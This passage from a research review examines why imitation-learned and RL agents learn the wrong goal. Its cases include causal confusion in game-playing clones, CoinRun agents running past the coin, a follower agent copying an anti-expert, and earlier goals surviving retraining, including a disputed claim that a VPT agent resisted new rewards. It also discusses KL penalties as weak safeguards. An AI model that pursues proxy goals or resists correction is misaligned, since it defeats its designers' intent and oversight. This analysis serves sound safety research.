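Nobody can list the true causes of every keypress in Quake, so the researchers measured something narrower. They took a recorded sequence of frames $o$ and actions $a$, and randomly replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, which gave an altered sequence $\tilde{o}$. They left the actions alone and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

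$$\text{score} = \sum \mathrm{KL}\big(f(o, a),\, f(\tilde{o}, a)\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's predicted distribution over the next action and KL is the same measure of difference as in VPT's penalty. A pure copycat would score zero, since it ignores the screen.

Yue and colleagues compared models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 6% to 100% of about 7,000 hours of play. Scores generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except when there was very little data. This is good evidence that scale makes this kind of policy less prone to copying actions without the reasons for them.

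The score is weaker evidence about causal confusion in general. A policy that braked whenever it saw the dashboard light would get a high score, because the light is part of the image. The score also kept rising after models began to overfit, so it can go up while predictions on new recordings get worse.

The result is even weaker evidence about goals. An agent might hit every tree out of habit or because it prefers to have wood. Both depend equally on what is on the screen, so swapping frames would disrupt either one.

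A more informative test in Quake requires the player to press three red buttons on the walls of a maze to open a door. Yue and colleagues report that P2P pressed all three in about 20% of trials without an instruction and in about 80% with the instruction "press the red button". There were only five runs per condition, so this is roughly one success against four. The researchers explain that many players press a button while turning around, so pressing it looks almost the same as walking past. P2P copied the players' route but often left out the button presses that were the reason for taking it.

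If P2P had been trying to open the door, we might expect it to go back for a missed button. But the instruction doesn't show that P2P acquired that goal either, since it names the action and not the purpose. A vision-language model generated P2P's training instructions after the recordings were made, inferring what someone might have told the player to do. The researchers' prompt for that model included pressing a switch to open a door as an example. P2P could have learned only that such words go with button presses. Telling it to "open the door" in a maze with a different mechanism would be a better test.

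### Where more data does not help

On their project page, Yue and colleagues go further and call scale a practical and robust solution to these problems. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) suggests that this is too optimistic. It compares policies that received the same information in two simulated tasks, except that some of the numbers were multiplied by 0.1 or 10. The policies performed very differently, even with virtually unlimited data and nearly identical training results.

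In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) wanted a small network to correct a robot's main policy by learning from an operator who takes over when something goes wrong. The network's target is the operator's action minus the main policy's action. If the network also receives the main policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and must then learn the operator's whole behavior from a handful of corrections. Guo and colleagues prove that this shortcut solves the training problem exactly, so more data would not remove it. They avoided it by withholding that input. In their view, causal confusion remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

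### What the demonstrator knew

In the toy problem, the policy's input included the obstacle, but often the reason for an action isn't in the recording. A Minecraft player may dig straight down because a friend on a voice call has said there are diamonds below. In P2P, the fitted curve for the largest model levels off at a perplexity of 1.11 for keypresses, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Part of that gap may come from information the players had and the model didn't, though randomness and the model's own limits could also explain it.

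*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes factors hidden only from the learner, such as the friend's tip, from factors hidden from both the learner and the demonstrator. The second kind adds misleading correlations to the demonstrations.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests what happens when a hidden factor changes. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", must find its way through a windy maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator instead gets a compass whose reading is disturbed by the wind. Suppose an eastward gust makes the compass point east and also makes the expert turn right. The imitator learns to turn right when the compass points east, so it steers into walls when the wind changes. A second task has a humanoid robot, hidden earth tremors and a misleading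 vibration sensor.

The remedy is to use a diagram of causes and effects to work out which inputs are safe, and to drop the rest. In these tasks, that means dropping the compass or the vibration sensor. Causal SQIL drops the same sensor but also lets the policy practice in the maze, with a reward for behaving like the expert. The table gives success rates after the hidden factor changed.

| Maze | Expert | Ordinary cloning | Cloning without the sensor | Causal SQIL |
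|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

With the ant, removing one input took cloning from complete failure to most of the expert's performance. We can learn little from the large humanoid maze, since even the expert nearly always failed there. These are failures of skill, not cases of goal misgeneralization.

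Tagor and colleagues also compared three other imitation methods with and without the misleading sensor. When the wind or tremors behaved as they had in the demonstrations, both versions performed about equally well, and sometimes the one with the sensor looked better. So testing under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem. The remedy also requires knowing the causal diagram in advance. Researchers can write one down for a simulated maze, but nobody has one for thousands of strangers playing Minecraft.

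### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Hidden information causes another error once a policy starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that whoever opens a box finds a prize. When the model then picks a box at random, its real chance of finding the prize is one half, but it predicts a prize with certainty because it treats its own guess as if the expert had made the choice.

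*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more dangerous example. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down when there may be ice. A self-driving car that learned from them but has no forecast could take its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

A gambling example from Ortega and colleagues shows how the error can reinforce itself. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a clone without this knowledge pulls machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to about 0.08. But if the clone treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, the pull multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine,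 by 6, while the loss only divides them by 3. The probability rises to 0.33, so losing makes the clone more likely to pull the same machine again. In two of three sample runs, a policy of this kind spent most of its 20 rounds on a wrong machine.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) found that under some conditions such a clone was still repeating its first choice after 2,000 rounds. A small change in the expert's error rate or the noise in the feedback could determine whether this happened.

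The hidden factor can also be the kind of person the clone is imitating. Suppose that 90% of the players in some Minecraft footage are builders and 10% are vandals. When there is an opportunity to break a neighbor's block, builders do so with probability 0.05 and vandals with probability 0.5. A clone that has seen nothing else about the player should break the block with probability $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.095$. Now suppose the game lags and the clone breaks a neighbor's block by accident. If it treats this as a demonstrator's action, then

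$$P(\text{vandal} \mid \text{break}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.095} \approx 0.53,$$

$$P(\text{another break}) \approx 0.53 \times 0.5 + 0.47 \times 0.05 \approx 0.29.$$

One accident has tripled the chance of further damage. After a second break, the probability that the player is a vandal is 0.92, and the probability of a third break is 0.46. This requires only that the network's predictions match the footage, not that the network wish to cause damage or store a player type. The calculation doesn't show whether networks do infer such types internally.

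*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a card game to show that telling a clone to succeed doesn't necessarily avoid this kind of error. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among winners who chose at random, two thirds began with a heart, because only a quarter of those who began with a diamond went on to choose two more. A model trained on random players and asked for a winning game therefore also begins with a heart two thirds of the time. It would choose two more diamonds if it began with one, but its first move reflects how the players in its data would have continued.

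### Actions as interventions

The remedy is for a policy to treat its own past actions as interventions, meaning events that it brought about and that say nothing about hidden facts. If $\theta$ is the hidden factor, $a$ the action and $o$ what the policy observes afterwards, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

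The second drops the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that a demonstrator with knowledge or character $\theta$ would have taken action $a$. The policy can still learn from the result of its action. In the Minecraft example, the probability of "vandal" stays at 0.10 after the accident, and the probability of another break stays at 0.095.

If the clone treats its own actions as interventions, a slip no longer changes how it plays afterwards, but the clone doesn't become a builder. Without slips, a clone that treats its actions as evidence of what kind of player it is behaves like a player drawn at random from the footage, and acts like a vandal in about one game in ten. A clone that treats them as interventions breaks blocks at the same average rate, but spreads the damage evenly over all its games. A designer who wants only builders still has to choose different footage or tell the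 clone which players to imitate.

Recordings alone are generally not enough to train such a policy. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the clone act and then asking the expert, who knows the hidden facts, what they would have done next. A fixed recording can't provide those answers once the clone does something the player didn't, because the rest of the recording no longer applies. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings can be enough under strong assumptions, including infinitely long demonstrations in which every situation and action keeps recurring. Their practical method lets the imitator explore the environment instead.

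Training a model on the results of its own actions also helps. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same correct setting, and the other five followed a code that only the experts knew. The network learned to expect the lock to open after its own guesses, as it always had for the experts. Further training on its own attempts, with failures labeled as failures, made its predictions of success much more accurate, reducing a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. It opened the lock about as often as before, roughly one time in six.

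How much this matters for clones of web video depends on what the screen shows. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible where observations make the hidden facts clear, and Vuorio and colleagues expect it to be large where most of the evidence comes from the demonstrator's actions. Hiding the clone's past keypresses from it would not fully solve the problem, because the next frame still shows their effects, such as the broken block.

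A small part of P2P's data, less than 1%, might help. In these recordings, a person watched the model play, took over when it got stuck or behaved strangely, and handed back control once it had recovered. From these recordings, Yue and colleagues trained only on the person's actions. Unlike ordinary recordings, they show what a player does after a mistake the player didn't make. To help with the broken block, though, the person would have to take over after the first break and leave the neighbor's other blocks alone.

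## CoinRun and the expert follower: agents that learned the wrong goal

A car that waits for its own brake light before braking has not learned to drive, but other agents learn the skills their designers wanted and use them to pursue goals the designers didn't intend. The two clearest experiments on this used reinforcement learning, not behavioral cloning. In one of them, though, the agent earned its reward by following an expert, which is about as close as reinforcement learning gets to learning from demonstrators.

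### The coin that never moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and touching an obstacle is fatal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When they moved the coin to random reachable places after training, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

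To separate lost skill from a wrong goal, the researchers counted two outcomes. An agent that died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level lacked skill. An agent that missed the coin but reached the end had the skill but went to the wrong place. An agent that simply runs right will also hit some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often this would happen if the coin were invisible.

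The scores are misleading without such a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with a different scoring method. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, only slightly more often than a script that just cycled through three ways of moving right, which got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it.

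Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than expected from the invisible-coin baseline, so seeing the coin may have influenced them slightly. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs, the agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably, and more variety helped further. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to find it anywhere in the level. The 100,000 different layouts had not had this effect because the coin was at the end of the level in all of them.

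The 2% figure is not a general rule. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they retrained it with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, it kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

### What the agents were pursuing

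The CoinRun agent may have been trying to get to the end, or it may have been heading for the wall next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases.

The training method also produced a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and helps improve the policy. Neither the policy nor the critic depended much on the coin, the only source of reward. The policy went right, while the critic's values were highest near the end wall and showed no clear effect from the coin. Because of this difference, a researcher who inferred the policy's goal from the critic would have gotten it wrong.

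Moving right is also about the simplest habit an agent could have in this game. The maze is better evidence of a goal in the behavioral sense, because reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze takes a different series of turns each time. Another game had keys that open chests, a setup similar to the Minecraft player's wood and tools. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, and only opening chests earned a reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

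Langosco and colleagues also used scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid to check whether their formal comparison of "agents" and "devices" could distinguish a wrong goal from lost skill. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. Paths that wandered randomly until they met a memorized route had a 7% probability. The measure worked on these paths, but the researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

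Which goal an agent learns can also depend on chance. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports on over 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of this experiment. Changing only the random seed could change the preference, so inspecting the training data would not have revealed which preference an agent had.

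### The partner who was always right

The agent in the other experiment came from a DeepMind project on learning by watching others, described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). It had to visit colored spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changed every game. It got a reward for entering the correct next sphere and a penalty for a wrong one. The order was impossible to guess, and trying spheres at random led to penalties (DeepMind, 2022). But the world often contained a partner, a scripted bot that always visited the spheres in the correct order and disappeared partway through the game. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order, and continue alone.

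Shah and colleagues replaced this expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They tested the agent in worlds with five spheres, using 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. The agent followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to another, collecting penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a total of 0 or 1. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. The agent did so badly with the anti-expert because it was good at following.

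The original agent's developers saw the same problem, and found that the agent would repeat the wrong route even after the partner had left. They considered this unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

With such a partner, "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "visit the spheres your partner visits" require the same actions. Training didn't reward the agent for following in itself, but following never lowered its reward. The agent's input included its past rewards, so it could in principle have noticed that something was wrong. In training, however, a penalty with the partner present meant that the agent had strayed and needed to follow more closely. The agent may therefore never have learned to treat a penalty as evidence that the partner was wrong.

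Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent has learned a wrong goal only if it is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training would be enough for it to do the task well. This agent could get around the world, but it may never have learned the skill of judging whether a partner is reliable, so it may not meet the definition. If brief training with a mix of good and bad partners fixed the problem, that would support calling it a wrong goal.

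It is also unclear what the agent remembers once the partner has gone. The original developers note that it could be the order of the spheres or just a route across the terrain. They suggest moving the spheres at the moment the partner disappears, which would distinguish the two.

Many of Shah and colleagues' examples were built to show goal misgeneralization, so they provide little evidence of how often it happens. The expert follower provides more, because its developers built it for another purpose.

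### From practice to recordings

Suppose a developer trains a policy to imitate recordings of people playing CoinRun, in levels that all have the coin at the end. A policy that goes to the coin and one that goes to the end of the level would predict every recorded keypress equally well, so they would have the same loss, and no amount of additional footage of the same kind would separate them. This part of the mechanism is the same whether the agent learns from rewards or from recordings, because it depends on what the training data contain.

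Shah and colleagues give a worked example of this with choices instead of rewards. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past bookings. In the first, she paid 7 for a nonstop night flight, when she could have paid 4 for a night flight with a stop or 8 for a daytime flight with a stop. The second was similar. Alice dislikes stops, night flights and high prices, with true weights of −5 for a stop, −3 for flying at night and −1 for each unit of price. Weights of −5, +2 and +1 fit both bookings just as well. An assistant that learned these would avoid stops and then pick the most expensive night flight it could find. A clone doesn't work out a reward and maximize it as this assistant does, but it would have the same gap in its data, since the bookings never show Alice choosing between two nonstop flights.

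The expert follower example applies less directly to agents that clone behavior from video. The expert follower learned to copy its partner as a proxy for the real task, and a few games with a bad partner could have exposed the difference through the reward. A clone's task is to copy, so if some players in the footage visit the spheres in the wrong order, it learns their mistakes too. More varied demonstrators don't teach it which players to copy unless something else in the data, such as a caption or a label, marks the good ones.

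Clones are also more likely to lose their skills when the scene changes. Reinforcement learning lets an agent practice in the situations its own mistakes lead to, but a clone learns only from the situations in its recordings. *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error therefore doesn't guarantee success when the policy acts. A clone that has run past a moved coin might keep going competently, which would be goal misgeneralization, or it might get stuck because no player in the footage was ever in that position, which would be a loss of skill instead.

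Training on short clips could cause a further problem. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-step games did not. An agent trained to imitate the opening minutes of Minecraft could similarly keep preparing for a stage it has already passed.

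*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) argues that policies cloned from demonstrators generalize better when the demonstrators have less information. A CoinRun player who knows that the coin is always at the end has no reason to look for it, while one who doesn't know may look around first, and the recording would show that search. Footage of new Minecraft worlds already has some of this advantage, because the players don't know where anything is.

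No published experiment seems to have cloned a policy from recordings in which the coin is always at the end and then moved the coin. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) both cloned policies for CoinRun, but they measured how well the clones generalized to new levels, with the object of the game unchanged. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, the clone's average score was 5.31. If the coin was worth 10, as in Langosco and colleagues' version, the clone failed about half the time even though the coin hadn't been moved, so it would be a poor subject for a test that requires the agent's skills to stay intact.

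The closest existing results are ambiguous. Gopher's redundant questions could reflect either a habit or a goal. The Minecraft agent that punched a villager had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and it may have mistaken the villager for a tree. Clones can probably acquire the wrong goal the way the CoinRun agents did, but this is an inference from the mechanism, and we don't know how often it happens.

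### Searching for the levels that matter

Moving the coin in some training levels works if the designer already suspects that the agent is ignoring it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a way to find such levels without knowing the proxy goal in advance. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the proxy can do badly in it at the true goal.

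Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that fails completely in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may settle on this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the error that training tolerates, some policy within that error perfectly pursues the proxy after deployment. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a policy.

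Their remedy uses regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return in a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V$ is the expected return under the true goal. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta).$$

In practice, an adversary (a program that selects training levels) keeps giving the agent the levels where its regret is highest. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, its regret is highest on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps selecting those levels even if they were rare at first.

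A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, and at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any mix of levels it meets after training. A weaker guarantee holds when the policy sees only part of the level.

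Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. When the mix of levels was fixed, agents learned the wrong goal unless levels that distinguished it from the intended goal were fairly common.

| Grid world | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed in a fixed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in a corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
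| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the corner world, every regret-based method tested succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method altered existing levels to make new ones and used an exact calculation of the best possible return. It was robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

But designers usually can't calculate the best possible return, so a more realistic version of the method estimated it from the agent's best result so far in each level. In the keys-and-chests world, this version did worse than the fixed mix, probably because the agent rarely did well enough in the distinguishing levels to show how much return it was missing. The methods also failed when there were no distinguishing levels, unless the alterations could create some.

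A fixed archive of videos lacks most of what this method needs. The adversary must put the agent in a chosen level and observe what it does, but an agent can't act inside a recording. The method also needs a reliable reward in unusual situations, and footage normally has no reward.

Developers could instead give more weight to clips that the clone predicts badly. Such clips might be rare but informative, like one in which a player turns back for a coin. Suppose that 2% of CoinRun recordings have a moved coin, and that the player turns back in a tenth of the frames in those recordings. If a clone that always runs right gives the player's actions in these frames a probability of 0.01, the frames add only about 0.009 to its average loss, so extra weight could help. But clips can also be hard to predict because the player was acting randomly or knew something that wasn't on screen. Regret avoids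 this problem by comparing the policy with the best achievable result, which prediction error alone doesn't do. Reweighting also can't add a situation that nobody recorded.

A person can sometimes supply the missing reward. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, tested a proprietary algorithm that relies on this. They let an agent explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without giving it any reward. The algorithm then produced two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "go right", and a person could pick the correct one by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The algorithm needed rewards from the original levels and the ability to play in new ones.

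World models could supply the new levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* trained agents on a curriculum of levels generated by a world model, which had learned from recorded play. These agents scored 17% higher on CoinRun than those trained with the best method that used the recordings without a world model. The experiment tested them on ordinary new levels, without moving the coin. A world model trained only on footage with the coin at the end might never generate a level with the coin anywhere else, and the adversary would then have no distinguishing levels to choose.

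## Retraining experiments: whether earlier goals survive new rewards

Developers who find that an agent has learned the wrong goal can train it further with a new reward. The old goal might then disappear, or it might remain alongside the new one. This matters for agents trained to imitate internet video because they, like VPT, can go through several rounds of training, each with a different aim.

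### Three new rewards for VPT's agents

One group of researchers retrained VPT's agents for three new tasks: exploring without dying, making an iron sword, and collecting items.

| Task | Rewards | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore and survive | 2 for each new patch of 4 by 4 blocks, 100 for each new type of terrain, 0.0002 for each step alive | 2 per point of damage, 300 for dying | Explored and avoided dangers |
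| Make an iron sword | Materials for the sword, in five phases | 50 for dying, 0.1 for each step | No meaningful progress |
| Collect items | 1 for common items such as dirt, 5 for coal or planks, 25 for rarer items | None | Collected items but kept dying |

For the survival task, the researchers started with the agent that Baker and colleagues had trained to get diamond pickaxes. They began 70% of games at night because agents often die at night and restart in daylight, so they would otherwise get little practice in the dark. The retrained agent explored new areas, avoided monsters, drowning and falls, and behaved differently by day and night. Most of its incentive to stay alive came from the penalties, since an hour of survival earned only about 14 points.

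The item collector started from the same pickaxe agent. Dying stops an agent from collecting items, so the researchers wanted to see whether the item collector would learn to protect itself without being rewarded for it. It gathered both common and rare materials effectively, but it never learned to eat or build a shelter, and it kept dying from hunger or attacks at night. The researchers think the pickaxe agent lacked these skills to begin with, and that its earlier training had narrowed its behavior to gathering.

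The length of VPT's training games supports this explanation. Each game lasted ten minutes, and a new Minecraft world starts in the morning with about ten minutes of daylight left. The pickaxe agent therefore had almost no experience of night during reinforcement learning, and its games were too short for hunger to matter much.

In the sword experiment, each phase rewarded different materials, and the policy from one phase was used to start the next. The researchers used rewards much larger than VPT's to try to override the agent's existing behavior. They also varied the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty over several orders of magnitude. In every case, the agent either kept behaving as before or deteriorated into random wandering.

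### Simpler explanations for the failed sword training

The researchers inferred from this resistance that the agent contained a mesa-optimizer, which kept pursuing goals from its earlier training instead of the new reward. But the resistance has several simpler explanations.

The agent had very little training. Each of the five phases lasted 10,000 game steps, with ten games running at once. Even if every game ran for all 10,000 steps, the total was 500,000 frames, about as many as in 42 of VPT's ten-minute games, whereas Baker and colleagues had used about 1.4 million games.

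The rewards were also hard to reach, and the researchers acknowledged that their agent was unlikely to find the right steps by chance. Until it did, it mostly received penalties, which may have taught it the wrong thing. The penalty for staying alive another 25 seconds equaled the penalty for dying, so an agent that expected to find no rewards could lose fewer points by dying early.

A KL penalty could explain why the agent kept its old behavior. Baker and colleagues found that a heavy penalty kept their agent from properly optimizing its reward, while a light one failed to protect its skills. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that the penalty is especially harmful when the original policy is overconfident. In its experiments, reducing the random variation around a policy's average action while holding that average fixed made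 the penalty very large, and learning slowed or failed.

With a light penalty, the agent could instead have forgotten what it knew, as VPT's agent probably did without any penalty. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that retrained agents often lose skills for situations they don't visit early in retraining. In the dungeon game NetHack, methods for preserving those skills helped raise the best score by a neural network from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points.

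*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) describes retraining the house-building VPT clone to collect one item at a time, in worlds where that item was nearby. The developers left most of the network unchanged and gradually reduced the KL penalty. The resulting policies also worked in random worlds, though they were better at collecting common materials such as cobblestone than at collecting sand.

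The survival experiment is also evidence against a mesa-optimizer that resists new rewards. The pickaxe agent changed its behavior when it could earn points just by walking somewhere new. If a mesa-optimizer had been strong enough to override the sword rewards, we would expect it to interfere with survival training too, unless the old goals happened to be compatible with exploring.

A better test would put the agent next to a crafting table with iron and sticks in its inventory, so it could discover the sword reward within a few actions. After it had earned that reward many times, researchers could offer it materials for either a sword or a pickaxe. If the agent kept choosing the pickaxe from unfamiliar starting points, even though the sword earned a higher reward, that would suggest an earlier preference had survived. But this result wouldn't show that the agent searches for ways to satisfy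 the preference, as a mesa-optimizer would.

### Maze agents that kept their first goal

An agent can also learn a new task well while keeping its old goal. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* with agents that moved through small mazes to reach an object. There were 12 possible objects, each a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

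The researchers trained 12 agents on a single object each, then retrained copies of every agent on each of the eight red and black objects, which produced another 96 agents. Each round of training lasted 3 million steps and used new mazes throughout. The retrained agents usually did worse just after the goal changed but quickly recovered.

To find out what the 108 agents preferred, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects. They added a new color and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 games with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

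They summarized these choices with Elo scores, the system used for rating chess players. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

If A scores 100 points more than B, the agent should choose A over B 64% of the time. Scoring only works if the agent's choices are reasonably consistent. No set of scores could describe an agent that usually preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds, and diamonds to crosses.

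Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across these agents and others trained with extra objects in the maze, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding near ties. The training had not required the agents to choose consistently between two objects. Because the agents had to find their way to the objects in new mazes, their preferences are goals in the behavioral sense. But a network that heads for whatever looks most like its training objects could make the same choices without any planning.

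Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, but also valued crosses. When the two objects shared a feature, training strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened the effect of the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on a red cross.

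Shape generally mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

### Predicting which preferences will last

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent using ten numbers, $w$, instead of the 4.8 million parameters in its network. The value of an object is

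$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's features, and the matrix $S$ describes how quickly agents learn about each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another. The model then simulates training. With no other object in the maze, each round raises the goal's value toward a target $1/\tau$ by changing only the numbers connected to that goal's features:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi.$$

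Suppose that agents learn about all features equally fast and never confuse them. Each feature's value starts at zero, and training moves the sum of an object's feature values to a target of 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. The agent then values red at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5. An agent trained only on the red cross would value cross at 1.

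This example reproduces the main findings without requiring any part of the agent to defend its old goal. The preference for diamonds survives because no diamond appeared in the second round, so the agent never lost points for pursuing one. The preference for crosses stays weak because the agent's preference for red already leads it to the goal.

In the full model, all 298 agents share 57 fitted parameters. The table shows the average prediction error, measured as the KL divergence from the agents' actual choices.

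| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Guess all outcomes equally | 0.368 |
| Use only the most recent goal | 0.204 |
| Use both goals but ignore their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Fit feature values separately to each agent's choices | 0.125 |

The last row shows the lowest error possible for any model that adds up separate values for each feature. Calculating it requires seeing the agent's choices first, whereas the full model comes fairly close using only the training history. Including the first goal improves predictions considerably, but the order of the goals matters little on average. A version fitted only to agents with one goal predicted the choices of agents with two goals much better than chance, with an error of 0.185.

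The experiment used one type of network, one kind of maze and one training run per agent. VPT's first round of training was imitation, not reinforcement learning, and its objectives were more complicated than finding a red diamond. Still, the experiment suggests that good performance on a new task is weak evidence that an old goal is gone, so developers also need to test the agent where the old and new goals conflict. According to the model, including the old goal object in the maze without a reward during retraining should reduce the agent's preference for it.

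### Why a KL penalty may not keep an agent close to people

In the sword experiment, a KL penalty may have kept the agent too close to its old behavior. Developers of language models also use KL penalties to stop reinforcement learning from producing behavior that people would never show, but these penalties can be too weak. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how this can happen when the reference policy is only a prediction of what trusted people would do.

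VPT penalizes the agent for no longer doing what the clone often did. Cohen and colleagues study the reverse penalty, for doing what the reference policy would rarely do. Suppose a clone takes some harmful action one time in a million, and training raises that to half the time. Before weighting, VPT's penalty would be about 0.7 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and the reverse penalty would be about 6.2. VPT's penalty would therefore be a poor safeguard against new kinds of behavior.

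Even the reverse penalty measures distance from the imitator, not from the people it imitates. Suppose people never take the harmful action, but the imitator gives it a small probability because its data don't rule it out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

Cohen and colleagues' main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behavior and favors those with shorter programs. It has four steps:

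1. In a new situation, the imitator can't be sure what the demonstrators would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.
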